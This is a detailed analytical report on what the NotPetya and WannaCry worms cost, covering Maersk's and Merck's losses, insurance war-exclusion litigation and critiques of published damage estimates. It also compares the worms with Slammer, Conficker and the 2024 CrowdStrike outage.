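Banks said that 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined his own staff of 2,000 at Maersk, although Deloitte mentions a team of just over 130. Sales and support staff learned to set up PCs so that the technicians could do other work. An early plan to send out the new software on USB sticks failed because no shop had enough of them. Maersk then sent the software over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to those companies' local offices, where people copied it onto sticks.

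### What the attack cost Maersk

In August 2017 Maersk expected NotPetya to cost it $200 million to $300 million, mainly in lost business and extra spending on IT and operations. By November it had narrowed the estimate to $250 million to $300 million, according to *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017). The company lost $1.5 billion that quarter, so NotPetya accounted for at most a fifth of the loss.

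Banks has given higher figures. In 2019 he put lost revenue at $350 million, and in 2025 he said the attack and recovery had cost $700 million, excluding lost revenue. Together these would total more than $1 billion, over three times what the company told its investors.

Maersk's accounts allow a rough check on the lost revenue. Between April and June 2017, Maersk Line carried the equivalent of 2.7 million forty-foot containers at an average of $2,086 each. If volume fell by 20 percent for ten days, the line lost about $120 million in revenue. The rest of the official estimate could cover IT costs and losses at the ports and Damco. Maersk Line would have lost $350 million only if the same drop in volume had lasted about four weeks.

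The official estimate is more reliable because Maersk gave it to investors in its financial reporting, while the $700 million figure comes from a conference talk eight years later. Banks may have included security improvements that the company did not count as a cost of the attack. Even $300 million was less than 1 percent of Maersk's annual revenue, and in August the company still expected a higher underlying profit than in 2016.

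### Merck

Merck, the American drug maker, reported larger losses than Maersk. The worm entered through a server in Merck's Ukrainian office and infected about 10,000 machines in 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end. These figures come from *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling on Merck's insurance by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey. Merck told the court that the attack took production facilities offline and disrupted research and sales.

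One of the affected products was Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Merck borrowed doses from the US government's paediatric vaccine stockpile to meet demand. The company attributed the shortfall partly to the production shutdown caused by NotPetya and partly to higher demand than it had planned for.

The first widely reported figure for Merck's losses was $870 million. The company later claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. In its 2017 annual report, Merck had reported about $260 million in lost sales that year and $285 million in other costs, after some insurance payments, and said it expected to lose more sales in 2018. The $1.4 billion figure is the most commonly quoted, but it comes from Merck's own claim, and the company had an interest in a high total. The New Jersey courts decided whether a policy exclusion applied and did not assess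 the amount.

### Losses at other companies

FedEx, Saint-Gobain and Reckitt Benckiser estimated the harm from NotPetya in their financial reports and trading statements. The $188 million figure for Mondelez comes from *Zurich Asserts War Exclusion in Rejecting Cyber Insurance Claim*.

| Company | Business | Reported loss | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedEx (TNT Express) | Parcel delivery | About $400 million | Lost business and recovery costs |
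| Saint-Gobain | Building materials | About €250 million | Sales; the loss of operating profit was about €80 million |
| Mondelez | Snacks | $188 million | Apparently $84 million in recovery costs plus lost sales |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | About £100 million | Sales, based on a one-point cut in forecast growth |

These amounts are not directly comparable. A company that loses a sale also avoids some costs, which is why Saint-Gobain's lost profit was about a third of its lost sales. Some customers may have bought the same goods later.

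NotPetya also hit Mondelez, affecting 1,700 of its servers and 24,000 laptops, according to court documents described in SC Media. Insurance Business' *Zurich, Mondelez settle longstanding lawsuit over $100 million claim* reports that the attack disrupted distribution and left customer orders unfilled.

### Insurers call it war

Mondelez had a property insurance policy from Zurich that covered physical loss or damage, including damage to data from "the malicious introduction of machine code", but Zurich refused to pay the company's NotPetya claim. According to Brookings' *How the NotPetya attack is reshaping cyber insurance*, Zurich's letter of June 1, 2018 relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government. Mondelez sued for more than $100 million. *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (Wood, 2022) reports that the two companies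 settled on October 27, 2022, the day their two-week trial was due to end. They did not disclose the terms.

Merck's dispute with its insurers led to a court ruling. The company had 26 property policies that expressly covered data corruption, with combined limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Most of the insurers denied the claim in August 2018, after their consultant concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible for NotPetya.

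On December 6, 2021, a New Jersey trial judge found that the war exclusion did not apply to Merck's NotPetya losses. No court had ever applied such an exclusion in remotely similar circumstances, and the insurers had kept virtually the same wording for years even as cyberattacks became common. The judge therefore concluded that Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to cover only traditional warfare. Many of the insurers settled, but eight appealed, with $699 million of coverage still in dispute.

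The insurers argued that "hostile" meant showing ill will or a desire to harm, and that the exclusion therefore covered any such act by a government. The appeals court rejected this on May 1, 2023. New Jersey law requires courts to read exclusions narrowly, and the judges held that this one required military action. They did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible, because the exclusion would not have applied even if it was.

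The court also reviewed older cases. In one, a war exclusion applied when a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon during the Vietnam War and burned it down. In another, the exclusion did not apply when hijackers blew up a Pan Am airliner after letting everyone off, because the hijacking was not a warlike operation between governments. The judges thought NotPetya had too little connection to military action, since it was an attack on an accounting software provider "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective".

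The court's description of the attack is open to question. Russian-backed forces had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, and American prosecutors have charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. If NotPetya was part of that conflict, Merck's position was similar to that of the milk plant, which nobody had meant to hit. The court's narrow reading of the policy supports the ruling better than its description of the attack does, because the insurers could have explicitly excluded state-backed cyberattacks but had not done so.

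K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) calls this the first appellate decision on whether a war exclusion applies to a state-sponsored cyberattack. The insurers took the case to New Jersey's Supreme Court but settled in January 2024, before the court ruled. Courts elsewhere need not follow the decision, and Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) suggests that an English court might well decide differently.

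### New exclusions since 2022

Insurers had already begun to rewrite their policies. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers operate, announced that from March 2023 standalone cyber policies would need an exclusion for state-backed attacks. At a minimum, policies had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's security or ability to function. They also had to state whether they covered computers outside the affected state, and how the parties would decide which state was responsible for an attack.

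Lloyd's did not impose a single wording. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) sorts the available clauses into types. The first four differ as follows.

| Type | Attack as part of a war | Other attack that significantly impairs a state | Any other state-backed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 2 | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| 3 | Excluded | Excluded only inside that state | Not excluded |
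| 4 | Excluded only inside the warring states | Excluded only inside that state | Not excluded |

The most widely used wording, LMA5567, is type 3. Attacks on individual companies generally fall below its threshold (Rosanes, 2026, *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus*). Lloyd's has not allowed type 4 in new or renewed policies since January 2025, so Lloyd's insurers that want to cover cyberattacks in a conventional war must do so explicitly and separately.

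Under a type 3 clause, Merck's claim would depend on whether NotPetya was part of a war. If it was, the exclusion would apply to Merck's computers everywhere, including those in New Jersey; otherwise it would not apply to losses outside Ukraine, even if the attack had significantly impaired Ukraine. In 2017 the parties could have argued about this for years. A similar Russian attack on Ukraine after the full-scale invasion of 2022 would be much easier to call part of a war, so such a policy might well not cover a foreign company harmed by it.

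These rules apply to cyber insurance, whereas Merck and Mondelez claimed on property policies. Since 2019 Lloyd's has also required every policy in its market to address cyber risk, according to the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body. But Simmons & Simmons report that many cyber war exclusions outside Lloyd's still use the same or nearly the same wording as before the Second World War. An insurer that uses such wording could face much the same argument that Merck won.

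Courts have not tested the newer clauses much either. Nobody knows exactly how badly, or for how long, an attack must impair a state before the clauses apply. Attribution could also delay payment. Ukraine blamed Russia for NotPetya within days, but Britain and the United States took almost eight months to do so publicly. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists many approved wordings, including several of Zurich's, that contain no attribution procedure. Insurers that use them must explain separately to Lloyd's how they expect to handle attribution.

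Some insurers have started to sell the cover that these clauses removed. *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators* (Recamara, 2026) describes a policy for American power, water and gas companies that expressly covers hostile cyber activity by states. The policy caps the total payout for each client and for all clients combined. The US government's terrorism insurance programme offers little help with such losses, because it covers a cyberattack only if the Treasury certifies it as terrorism, which requires the attack to be violent or coercive. In March 2026 the Treasury asked for public comments on whether to change the programme.

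## How much the two worms cost in total

Nobody has a full count of what either worm cost. Company reports cover only the direct losses of some large victims. A total would also have to include losses to smaller victims and governments, and indirect losses to customers and suppliers whose own computers were not infected. The most widely quoted totals are $10 billion for NotPetya and $4 billion for WannaCry, but nobody has published the calculation behind either figure.

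### The White House figure

The $10 billion figure became well known through Andy Greenberg's article on NotPetya in Wired in August 2018. Halstead and Righetti trace it to Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser and the administration's most senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack. Writers usually call it the White House estimate. Halstead and Righetti found no public calculations behind it, so outsiders can't tell which countries it covers or whether it includes indirect losses.

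Bossert may well have seen information that companies did not publish, which is a reason to take the figure seriously. But the government was publicly blaming Russia for the attack, so it had little reason to choose a low number.

Other estimates add less support than they seem to. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) collected five figures for NotPetya. He set aside two as outliers, $3 billion and $57 billion, which are the ends of a range from RAND researchers. A third, $8 billion, comes from an off-the-cuff remark he had made himself at an insurance workshop. He gives $10 billion as the highest of the three figures he kept and $9.3 billion as their average, so the two besides his own must both be $10 billion. Those two probably both go back to Bossert, in which case the agreement he finds is between one official's figure and his own remark.

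### Losses passed on to customers

Halstead and Righetti searched the academic literature and found only one study that estimates NotPetya's cost and explains its method. That study is *Pirates without Borders* (2020), by Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, three economists in the US Federal Reserve system. They revised it in 2021 and later published it in a journal.

To measure direct losses, they first searched American company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for firms that NotPetya had hit. They left out Ukrainian and Russian firms, government agencies, hospitals and other organisations without public accounts. The remaining eight companies, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, reported losses totalling $1.8 billion.

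They then used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight companies. For each group, they measured the change in profits before interest and tax, as a share of assets. They subtracted the change at similar firms with no such connection, much as Ghafur and colleagues compared infected and uninfected hospital trusts.

Here "similar" means in the same country, industry and size group. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of two American makers of medical equipment, one of which ships with Maersk and the other with a rival line. Profits in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2017, so the comparison seems fair.

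Customers' profits fell by 1.3 percentage points of assets relative to the comparison firms, a large drop given that the typical firm in the sample earned about 5 percent of its assets. The losses were concentrated among customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected supplier's industry. Their profits fell by 2.9 points, while customers with five or more such suppliers had no measurable loss. This pattern is consistent with the disruption causing the losses, because a firm with several shipping companies to choose from can move its cargo to another one.

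Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers or on the customers' own customers. The affected customers drew on cash and bank credit but did not cut jobs or investment. Within six months they had taken on 13 to 15 percent more new suppliers in the relevant industries than similar firms.

### Where the $7.3 billion comes from

Crosignani and colleagues estimate the customers' total losses at $7.3 billion, which they call conservative. Adding the $1.8 billion of direct losses gives $9.1 billion, close to the White House figure. The $7.3 billion is lost profit, although Halstead and Righetti call it revenue at one point. The direct losses include lost sales, so the two amounts measure somewhat different things.

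A bigger problem is that the $7.3 billion seems to come from applying the 1.3-point effect to the affected customers' profits instead of their assets. A footnote explains that the paper combined the effect with the average assets and profitability of customers in four size groups. According to the paper's summary statistics, these customers together had about $9.1 trillion in assets and earned about $560 billion a year. A fall in profit equal to 1.3 percent of their assets would be about $118 billion a year, while 1.3 percent of their profits is $7.3 billion.

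The larger figure isn't credible either. It would mean that customers lost about 65 times as much in a year as the companies the worm had hit. The largest quarter of the customers held about 80 percent of the assets, and the average effect across all customers may not apply to them. If their profits fell by much less than 1.3 points, the true total could be anywhere between the two figures, or below both.

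The effect's 95 percent confidence interval is also wide, running from about 0.1 to 2.5 points. Even if the method of scaling up were sound, that would turn $7.3 billion into a range of roughly $0.7 billion to $14 billion. The total also changed substantially between versions of the study. The October 2020 draft by Crosignani and colleagues put customers' losses at $10 billion, and MLex's *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* reported an even higher figure.

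The study is good evidence that NotPetya hurt firms it never infected, but it doesn't establish by how much. Its estimate is therefore only weak support for the White House figure, even though the two are close.

### Is $9.1 billion too high or too low?

Even if every company's loss figure were accurate, adding them up could overstate the cost to the economy. When FedEx could not deliver a parcel, a rival may have delivered it instead, so part of FedEx's loss may have been the rival's gain. The estimate for customers could also be too high for this reason. If a Maersk customer lost sales to a competitor in the comparison group, the gap between them would include both the customer's loss and the competitor's gain.

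Some sales were delayed rather than lost. The skin-care company Beiersdorf, one of the eight, said that €35 million of sales had moved from the second quarter of 2017 to the third. By contrast, money spent on rebuilding computers is a real loss, because people could have used the time and equipment for something else.

The estimate also omits all losses in Ukraine, which probably had most of the infections, and those of governments and privately held companies elsewhere. Saint-Gobain, whose losses the 2020 draft put at $387 million, was left out because the database had no information on its customers from before the attack. The study puts Merck's losses at $670 million, less than half of what the company later claimed from its insurers.

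Halstead and Righetti tried to correct for the missing Ukrainian losses, allowing for the country's lower incomes, and got a worldwide total of roughly $17 billion. This correction is probably too large. They put the original $9.1 billion at about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars, so the correction implies that Ukraine lost at least $4.6 billion, while the usual estimate is $560 million.

Dollars are an imperfect measure of the harm. A loss of $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one, and income per person in Ukraine was then a tenth to a twentieth of that in other affected countries. Ukraine may therefore have suffered most of the harm to people's welfare while bearing a small share of the financial cost.

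A lower limit on the direct losses is easier to estimate. The eight companies' $1.8 billion, Saint-Gobain's losses and Merck's full claim come to about $2.9 billion. Ukraine's losses, at $200 million to $560 million, bring the total to a little over $3 billion. That total includes some lost sales rather than lost profit, but it leaves out every other victim and all indirect losses. NotPetya therefore very probably cost more than $1 billion, the threshold in California's AI law, even if the White House figure is far too high. Whether the full cost reached $10 billion depends mainly on indirect losses, which nobody has measured well.

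### Scaling up from Ukraine

Halstead and Righetti also estimated NotPetya's cost from Ukraine's losses, a method they consider less reliable. They divided $560 million by 500,000 Ukrainian infections to get about $1,100 per infection. They then scaled this figure for other countries in proportion to income per person. Germany's was 17 times Ukraine's, for example, so they assumed each infection there cost about $19,000. Multiplying each country's figure by a rough estimate of its infections gave a worldwide total of $2.6 billion.

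The 500,000 infections come from an anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security company, who based the number on what he had seen while helping large firms recover. It is 25 times Microsoft's upper limit for the whole world. Surprisingly, this hardly matters. Halstead and Righetti assume that 75 percent of infections were in Ukraine, so there was one infection abroad for every three there. If *L* is Ukraine's loss and *k* is how many times more an average infection cost abroad, then

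total = L × (1 + k/3)

The number of infections cancels out. A total of $2.6 billion implies that *k* was about 11.

The result depends heavily on the other two inputs. If Ukraine lost only $200 million, which Johansmeyer thinks possible, the total falls to about $900 million. If Ukraine had half the infections rather than three-quarters, the total rises to almost $7 billion.

The $2.6 billion figure is almost certainly too low. Subtracting Ukraine's share leaves about $2 billion for the rest of the world. The eight companies had already reported a combined $1.8 billion, and adding Saint-Gobain brings the total above $2 billion before counting any other foreign victim.

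### Estimates for WannaCry

The evidence for WannaCry's cost is even weaker. The usual figure of $4 billion comes from Cyence, a company that models cyber risk for insurers. CBS News reported on May 16, 2017, four days after the outbreak began, that losses "could reach" that amount. Another outlet attributed an estimate of $8 billion to Cyence. Halstead and Righetti could not find the original source or the calculations for either estimate.

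They found no systematic study of WannaCry's total cost, so they made their own estimates.

| Basis | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cyence's estimate during the outbreak | $4 billion, or $8 billion in one report | No published calculation |
| NotPetya's cost per infection | At most about $4 billion | Uncertain infection counts |
| Losses at English hospitals, scaled up to the world | About $1 billion | Very subjective assumptions |
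| Cost as a share of the NHS budget, applied to world output | $4.4 billion to $68 billion | WannaCry hit the NHS unusually hard |

Halstead and Righetti multiply 230,000 WannaCry infections by NotPetya's cost per infection, $17,000, which gives $3.9 billion. This assumes that a WannaCry infection cost no more than a NotPetya infection. The assumption is reasonable because NotPetya usually made the whole disk unusable, while WannaCry mainly encrypted files.

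They say they got the $17,000 by dividing $10 billion by 664,000 NotPetya infections, but that gives only about $15,000. They appear to have used $11.3 billion, which is Crosignani and colleagues' $9.1 billion in 2023 dollars. At $15,000 per infection, the upper limit for WannaCry would be about $3.5 billion.

That slip makes little difference. A much larger problem with the same calculation is that the $11.3 billion leaves out Ukraine's losses, while the 664,000 infections include Ukraine's machines, which are three-quarters of the total. Dividing the $11.3 billion by only the infections outside Ukraine gives nearly $70,000 per infection, which raises the limit for WannaCry to about $16 billion. If NotPetya infected far fewer than 664,000 machines, as most published counts suggest, each infection cost more and the limit is higher still.

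Company figures are a more reliable check. Maersk, Merck and Mondelez together lost about 128,000 machines and reported about $1.15 billion in losses, according to sources cited by Crosignani and colleagues. That is roughly $9,000 per machine. At that rate, 230,000 WannaCry infections would have cost about $2 billion. This estimate excludes indirect losses, and it is probably too high for direct losses because WannaCry did less damage to each machine and most victims did not lose their entire network.

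Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion, and they use $1 billion as their main estimate. That range is plausible, but the true cost could lie outside it, so WannaCry may not have passed the $1 billion threshold, although NotPetya almost certainly did.

### Johansmeyer's list of cyber catastrophes

The most complete list for checking whether these were the costliest cyberattacks ever comes from Johansmeyer, who works in reinsurance and used to run a service that estimates insurers' losses from disasters. It has 24 events from 1998 to 2024 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected a significant number of victims, so it leaves out attacks on a single company. He chose $800 million instead of $1 billion because the lower threshold added two events to a small dataset.

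He found 93 estimates in 20 public sources. If an event had only one estimate, he used it. If several were close together, he used a figure near their average or the one from the most credible source. If they disagreed widely, he used his judgment. For a 1998 virus called Chernobyl, his only source gave a range of $250 million to "several billion", so he chose $1 billion and called the result "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

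NotPetya ranks tenth on this list. The two costliest events are SoBig and MyDoom, email worms from 2003 and 2004 that spread when people opened attachments.

| Event | Year | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Johansmeyer's choice | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | $30 billion | $37.1 billion | $37 billion | $73 billion |
| MyDoom | 2004 | $4 billion | $38.5 billion | $38 billion | $72.8 billion |
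| NotPetya | 2017 | $3 billion | $57 billion | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| WannaCry | 2017 | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $5.2 billion |

The figures for the older worms are poor. Several come from what Johansmeyer calls listicles, popular articles with titles like "The Top 10 Worst Computer Viruses in History", and he suspects many of them copied the same numbers. Six of the eight estimates for MyDoom are about $38 billion, but their sources include company blogs and a magazine article. The most authoritative of the six comes from Mi2g, a London security firm that announced its figures while outbreaks were still under way. Johansmeyer also chose the higher of two groups of estimates for SoBig because Mi2g was involved.

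Mi2g never published its method, and critics accused it of exaggerating to attract customers. Johansmeyer replies that Mi2g's figures look unremarkable by today's standards, and suggests that criticism from other experts is a sign of the company's credibility. This is a weak defence, because the critics' complaint was that the numbers were too high.

Halstead and Righetti give several reasons to distrust the old figures. Estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion at a 2003 congressional hearing that Johansmeyer uses as a source. The creator of the Melissa worm admitted in a plea agreement to causing more than $80 million in damage. Johansmeyer treats that figure as an outlier and uses $1.3 billion. The admitted figure is only a minimum, but that alone can't easily explain a sixteenfold gap.

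They also compare Mi2g's data with an annual survey of American organisations, run with the FBI. Mi2g's data implies that damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while losses in the survey rose by a factor of 1.6. If damage had followed the survey, major attacks in 2003 would have cost about $4 billion, not $120 billion. The survey covered many kinds of computer crime and had gaps, so it could have missed a real surge in worms. Still, a difference this large makes Mi2g's numbers very doubtful. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

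Public estimates for MOVEit, a mass theft of data in 2023, ran as high as $15.8 billion, based on a standard cost for each stolen record. Johansmeyer noticed that this method assigned one small insurer a loss equal to nearly 80 percent of its annual premiums, asked people in the industry, and settled on $1 billion. This was sensible, but nobody has checked the estimates for SoBig or MyDoom in the same way. His finding that 82 percent of all losses occurred before 2005 may therefore partly reflect less scrutiny of the older figures.

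### The costliest cyberattacks, or modest ones?

Johansmeyer, writing in The Loop, denied that NotPetya was the costliest cyberattack in history, though he conceded that this was hard to settle. He also wrote that the stock market had not responded to the attack. That may be true of the market as a whole, but Crosignani and colleagues found that shares in the eight companies fell about 5 percent on average around the time the companies disclosed their losses.

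Halstead and Righetti think the two worms may be the costliest ever, and cite a US government review in which the most expensive other incident, the theft of records from the federal personnel office, cost $760 million. The worms' ranking depends on how far one discounts the old estimates. If those from before 2005 are ten times too high, SoBig and MyDoom each cost about $7 billion in 2025 dollars, less than NotPetya. NotPetya would still rank behind two worms of 2007 and 2008, StormWorm and Conficker, in Johansmeyer's data. But he has only one estimate for StormWorm and four nearly identical ones for Conficker, so those figures aren't much more reliable than the older ones. NotPetya and WannaCry are first and second on his list for the years since 2009, so the sources agree about that period.

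NotPetya is therefore probably the costliest cyberattack on record. The case for ranking WannaCry second is much weaker, because if it cost $1 billion, it would rank below several events on the list even after large discounts to their estimates.

Johansmeyer argues that all these losses are modest beside those from natural disasters. *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) uses an earlier list of 21 cyber events, which cost $310 billion in total since 1998. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion between 1998 and 2021, nearly 14 times as much. By his figures, WannaCry reached some 150 countries and cost $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian mainly hit Florida and the Carolinas and cost around $100 billion. He attributes the gap largely to how much faster people can repair the damage from a cyberattack.

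The newer list totals about $356 billion, only slightly more than the $320 billion Johansmeyer gives for natural disasters in 2024 alone. His January 2026 slides, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026), put the 2024 disasters at $635.8 billion, so the figures for natural disasters are not very firm either. The comparison also favours his conclusion somewhat, because disaster totals include many small events, while his cyber totals leave out single-company attacks and anything below $800 million. Neither problem is big enough to close a fourteenfold gap.

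If estimates from before 2005 are ten times too high, his total for cyberattacks falls from $356 billion to about $92 billion, which strengthens this part of his case. NotPetya could be the costliest cyberattack on record and still have cost much less than a major hurricane.

The old figures matter more for estimating how much damage a worm could do. If SoBig and MyDoom each cost more than $70 billion, email worms without a file-wiping payload have come fairly close to the $100 billion in OpenAI's policy. If those figures are inflated, the most damaging worm so far cost around a tenth of that $100 billion. Johansmeyer thinks people exaggerate the danger, but he relies on the higher figures, which suggest that worms can do more damage.

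## Slammer, Conficker and the CrowdStrike outage compared

WannaCry and NotPetya both spread quickly, reached many computers and left them unusable, so it is hard to tell from these two attacks alone how much speed, reach and disruption each added to the damage. Three other events help to separate these factors. The Slammer worm of 2003 crossed the internet in minutes but had no destructive payload. The Conficker worm of 2008 infected millions of computers but did very little with them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, with no attacker and no destroyed data.

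### Slammer: speed without a payload

Slammer started spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003. It exploited a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database software. A researcher had found the flaw the previous July, and Microsoft had released a patch before the details became public.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports 74,856 infected addresses recorded in the first half hour. The true number was higher, because programming mistakes limited each copy of the worm to part of the internet, and many copies never tried an address that the researchers were watching.

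In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), the same researchers estimate that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, give or take a second. Code Red took 23 to 37 minutes to double, depending on the estimate. Starting from one machine, Slammer needed about 16 doublings to reach 75,000:

log₂(75,000) ≈ 16.2

16.2 × 8.5 seconds ≈ 138 seconds

If its doubling time had stayed constant, the worm would have infected every vulnerable machine in a little over two minutes. The growth model used earlier for Code Red allows for slower growth near the end. Under that model, Slammer would have infected half the vulnerable machines in 138 seconds and 90 percent less than half a minute later.

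The real outbreak was slower than the model predicted. Moore and colleagues say only that Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, because their monitoring could not time the infections precisely. But they could measure the worm's traffic, which fitted the model closely at first and then abruptly levelled off.

Network capacity limited how fast Slammer could spread. Code Red had to open a connection to each address it tried and wait for a reply, so it spent most of its time waiting. Slammer fitted into a single small message and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Early on, each machine sent about 4,000 a second on average. At that rate, 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million a second. The actual peak, after about three minutes, was around 55 million, less than a fifth of that. Infected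 machines on the same network had to share its connection, and some networks shut down completely under the load.

This traffic did nearly all the harm. Many organisations lost their internet connections, and routers crashed. Part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, as did the data-entry terminals used by emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington. Moore and colleagues also mention cancelled flights and interference with elections. Most of the companies that run the internet's main links stayed online.

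Many network administrators had blocked the worm's messages within an hour. Slammer was about as easy to block as a worm can be, since its messages were easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. The blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable machine. Maersk also responded too late in 2017, when it took hours to shut down its network and NotPetya needed seven minutes to spread.

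Slammer also did all this with few targets. Halstead and Righetti's definition of an elite exploit requires more than ten million vulnerable systems, and Slammer seems to have had fewer than 100,000 within reach. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm this fast could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour, so an outbreak could also spread through less popular software.

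Slammer is good evidence that a worm can spread too fast for people to respond. It is weaker evidence about how much damage speed does by itself, because Slammer did harm by congesting networks, which WannaCry and NotPetya mostly did not do. Moore and colleagues thought the effects would probably have been far more severe with a malicious payload, but they did not estimate how much more. Businesses and hospitals also depended less on computers in 2003 than in 2017, so the same outbreak would probably have done more harm in 2017.

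### Conficker: millions of machines, barely used

Conficker exploited a Windows flaw that, like the one behind EternalBlue, let an attacker run code on a remote machine without a password. Microsoft considered the flaw serious enough to release a patch on October 23, 2008, outside its usual monthly schedule. The worm appeared 29 days later. In January 2009 the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

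The fullest account of Conficker is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. It draws on interviews with 15 members of the industry group that fought the worm. A second version, released in late December, also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords. Conficker infected computers in the British, French and German militaries.

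A year after the first version of Conficker appeared, between five and thirteen million computers were infected. One researcher put the peak at 15 million, which others thought too high, but almost everyone accepted a figure above five million. Even five million is more than ten times the usual count for WannaCry.

Conficker turned these computers into a botnet, a network of infected machines that one operator controls remotely. Every day, each machine with an early version of the worm generated a list of 250 web domains and tried to contact them. The operator could register any one of them and leave new instructions there. Encryption stopped anyone else from giving the machines instructions this way.

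Researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists of domains, so they could predict the lists and register the domains first. FireEye, a security firm, had recently tried this against another botnet, Srizbi, but lost control after about two weeks because it could not afford to keep registering domains. This time Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the companies that manage domains such as .com worked together. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, waived its fees. By February 12, 2009, the group had registered every domain on Conficker's lists for the next ten days.

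Conficker's author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 domains a day from April 1, spread across the registries of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade those registries to help, and most of them did. Each machine tried only 500 of the domains, so about 1 percent of the machines would have contacted any one domain the group missed that day. With the earlier versions, nearly all of the machines could have contacted a missed domain.

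The group missed some domains, and two left unregistered in March let more machines upgrade to the new version. Nearly a million upgraded in all. Those machines could also pass updates directly to one another without using a domain.

Nothing happened on April 1, when journalists had predicted trouble. About a week later, the author used the direct connections between machines to install a program for sending spam and fake antivirus software meant to frighten people into paying for it. The update that installed them was set to delete itself on May 3. The Rendon Group knew of no later activity by the author, whom nobody had publicly identified.

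Members of the group thought their biggest success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet. They thought their biggest failure was not cleaning up the infected computers, though some believed a cleanup had never been realistic. The Rendon Group observes that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest". Several members thought a determined author would have found a gap in their defences.

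The timing supports this doubt. Conficker began contacting its list of domains in late November 2008, and large-scale blocking did not start until about two months later. By the end of December the worm was already on at least a million computers. Apart from the few domains that researchers had registered by hand, nothing stopped the author from sending those computers a wiper. In April the author could have sent one to hundreds of thousands of machines, but sent spam software and a scam instead.

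The author's restraint therefore explains at least part of the outcome. The blocking may still have mattered a great deal, since it cut off millions of machines infected with earlier versions, and some members suspected that the attention had scared the author off. The review isn't enough to settle this, because it relies on the opinions of the group's own members and nobody has been able to ask the author.

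This defence also worked only because Conficker needed instructions from its makers. WannaCry and NotPetya already carried their payloads, so cutting them off from their makers would not have protected the files on infected machines. The exception was WannaCry's kill switch, which its makers had built in themselves.

Conficker ranks above NotPetya in Johansmeyer's data on past losses, which implies that it cost more than $13 billion in 2025 dollars. That seems far too high for a worm that was designed to stay unnoticed and did so little. Even spread over 15 million machines, the loss would be nearly $900 each. More machines than that may have caught the worm over the years, and companies and governments did spend money on removing it, but many of the infected computers ran pirated copies of Windows, and millions of owners never cleaned them up.

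### The CrowdStrike outage: disabled computers without an attack

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors an organisation's computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent out a routine update with an error that made Windows computers crash. It corrected the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices. The effects were still large because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

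CrowdStrike sent the faulty update directly to every affected computer, and the fault did not spread from one computer to another. M.E.Doc's update system had delivered NotPetya to its first victims in much the same way. The CrowdStrike update reached almost 30 times as many machines as the usual count for WannaCry.

#### Repair

Correcting the update did not fix computers that could no longer start. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) say in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* that someone had to repair each affected computer by hand.

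That was not true everywhere. Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, describe the recovery at ECU Health, their own group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. It had 8,647 crashes across about 14,500 devices. Restarting fixed most of them once the corrected update was available, and 729 devices, or about 8 percent, needed hands-on work. Technicians fixed many of these by starting them in a limited mode and deleting the faulty file. ECU Health recovered most of its devices within 24 hours.

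It was also lucky because the update arrived just after midnight, when few people were using the servers that give staff access to patient records. Many of those servers were idle and escaped the crash, so the records system kept running.

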